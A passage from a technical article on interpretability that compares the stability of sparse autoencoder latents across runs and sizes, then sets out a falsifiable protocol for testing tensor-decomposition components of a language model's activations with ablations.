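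The studies disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues got their best results from TopK and BatchTopK. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less consistent than SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty, and so did Chen and colleagues, who looked only at small groups of strongly responding latents in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Differences in tuning may explain the conflict, but no one has compared these SAEs under the same conditions.

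Agreement between runs also doesn't reliably show whether the components are correct. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE twice as many latents as there were true directions, each run matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95, but the runs matched each other at only 0.77, because different runs could learn different near-copies of the same direction. Conversely, PCA returns the same components on every run, but they are the sum and difference of the two features rather than the features themselves.

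Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents matter less individually, since masking four times as many of them as stable ones did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable latents of different runs also lay in similar subspaces, which suggests that their directions differ between runs but stay within the same region. However, the effective dimension of these subspaces is about 60% of the dimension of the whole space, so even a random direction would lie largely inside them. The result still resembles the case of CP components that share a layer factor, where the data determine a plane but not the directions in it.

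Dictionary size causes a further ambiguity, much like the chosen rank in CP. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 Small. Larger SAEs contained some latents that smaller ones lacked and others that combined several of the smaller SAE's latents. In the paper's example, each object has one of three colors and one of three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each color and each shape, with two active per object. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active per object. The sparsity penalty favors the nine combined latents, even if the network represents color and shape separately.

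### A worked protocol

Barez and colleagues report recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. For CP, this means deciding in advance which result would count against each component.

Suppose an analyst studies a 12-layer model whose activation vectors have 768 coordinates. The analyst uses 1,200 prompts of equal length, 300 each in formal French, informal French, formal English and informal English, and records the vector at the last token of each prompt at every layer. The analyst randomly divides the prompts into three sets of 400, two for fitting and one for interventions.

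1. Write down the preprocessing, the ranks to try and the thresholds for every later step.
2. Fit the first two sets at ranks 6, 8 and 10. Keep a component only if its layer factor and its feature factor both have cosines above 0.9 with a counterpart in every other fit, and compare the fits with surrogate tensors.
3. Plant a known component as large as the smallest one kept, and repeat step 2. If the planted component does not come back, drop the components of that size.
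4. Run the same prompts through ten randomly initialized copies of the model and compare the prompt factors.
5. Collect other text, mix French and English in different proportions to form several contexts, and decompose the covariance matrices from layer 8. Look for the same directions.
6. Name the remaining components and write down what removing each one should change and what it should leave alone.
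7. On the third set, estimate each component's strength, subtract the component at layer 8 and let the model continue. Do the same with 99 random directions of equal size, and with the sums and differences of pairs of components.

The outputs to measure are the total probability of French words and, for French prompts, the balance between the formal "vous" and the informal "tu". Suppose that four components appear in the first fit:

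| Component | Proposed meaning | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strong for French prompts | French text | Removal makes French words less likely and leaves the balance of "vous" and "tu" alone | The balance shifts as well, which suggests a blend with formality |
| B: strong for formal prompts | Formal text | Removal shifts the balance toward "tu" and leaves the language alone | Many random directions shift the balance as much |
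| C: equal for all prompts, rising with depth | A signal that builds up over the layers | Surrogates lack a component with this profile | Surrogates produce the same profile |
| D: strong for three prompts | A rare topic | The same direction appears in the second set | No match in the second set, even after adding more prompts on the topic |

A component that changes its predicted output more than all 99 random directions do has a *p*-value of 0.01. If the analyst tests ten components with no special role, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one passes, so the analyst should recheck any surprising result on a fresh set of prompts.

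Comparing A and B with their sum and difference shows how specific the claim about them can be. If removing A changes only the language, removing B changes only the formality, and removing either the sum or the difference changes both, the analyst has evidence for these two directions. If the sum and difference separate the two behaviors just as well, the evidence supports only the plane that A and B span, and the analyst should report that plane without naming the directions.
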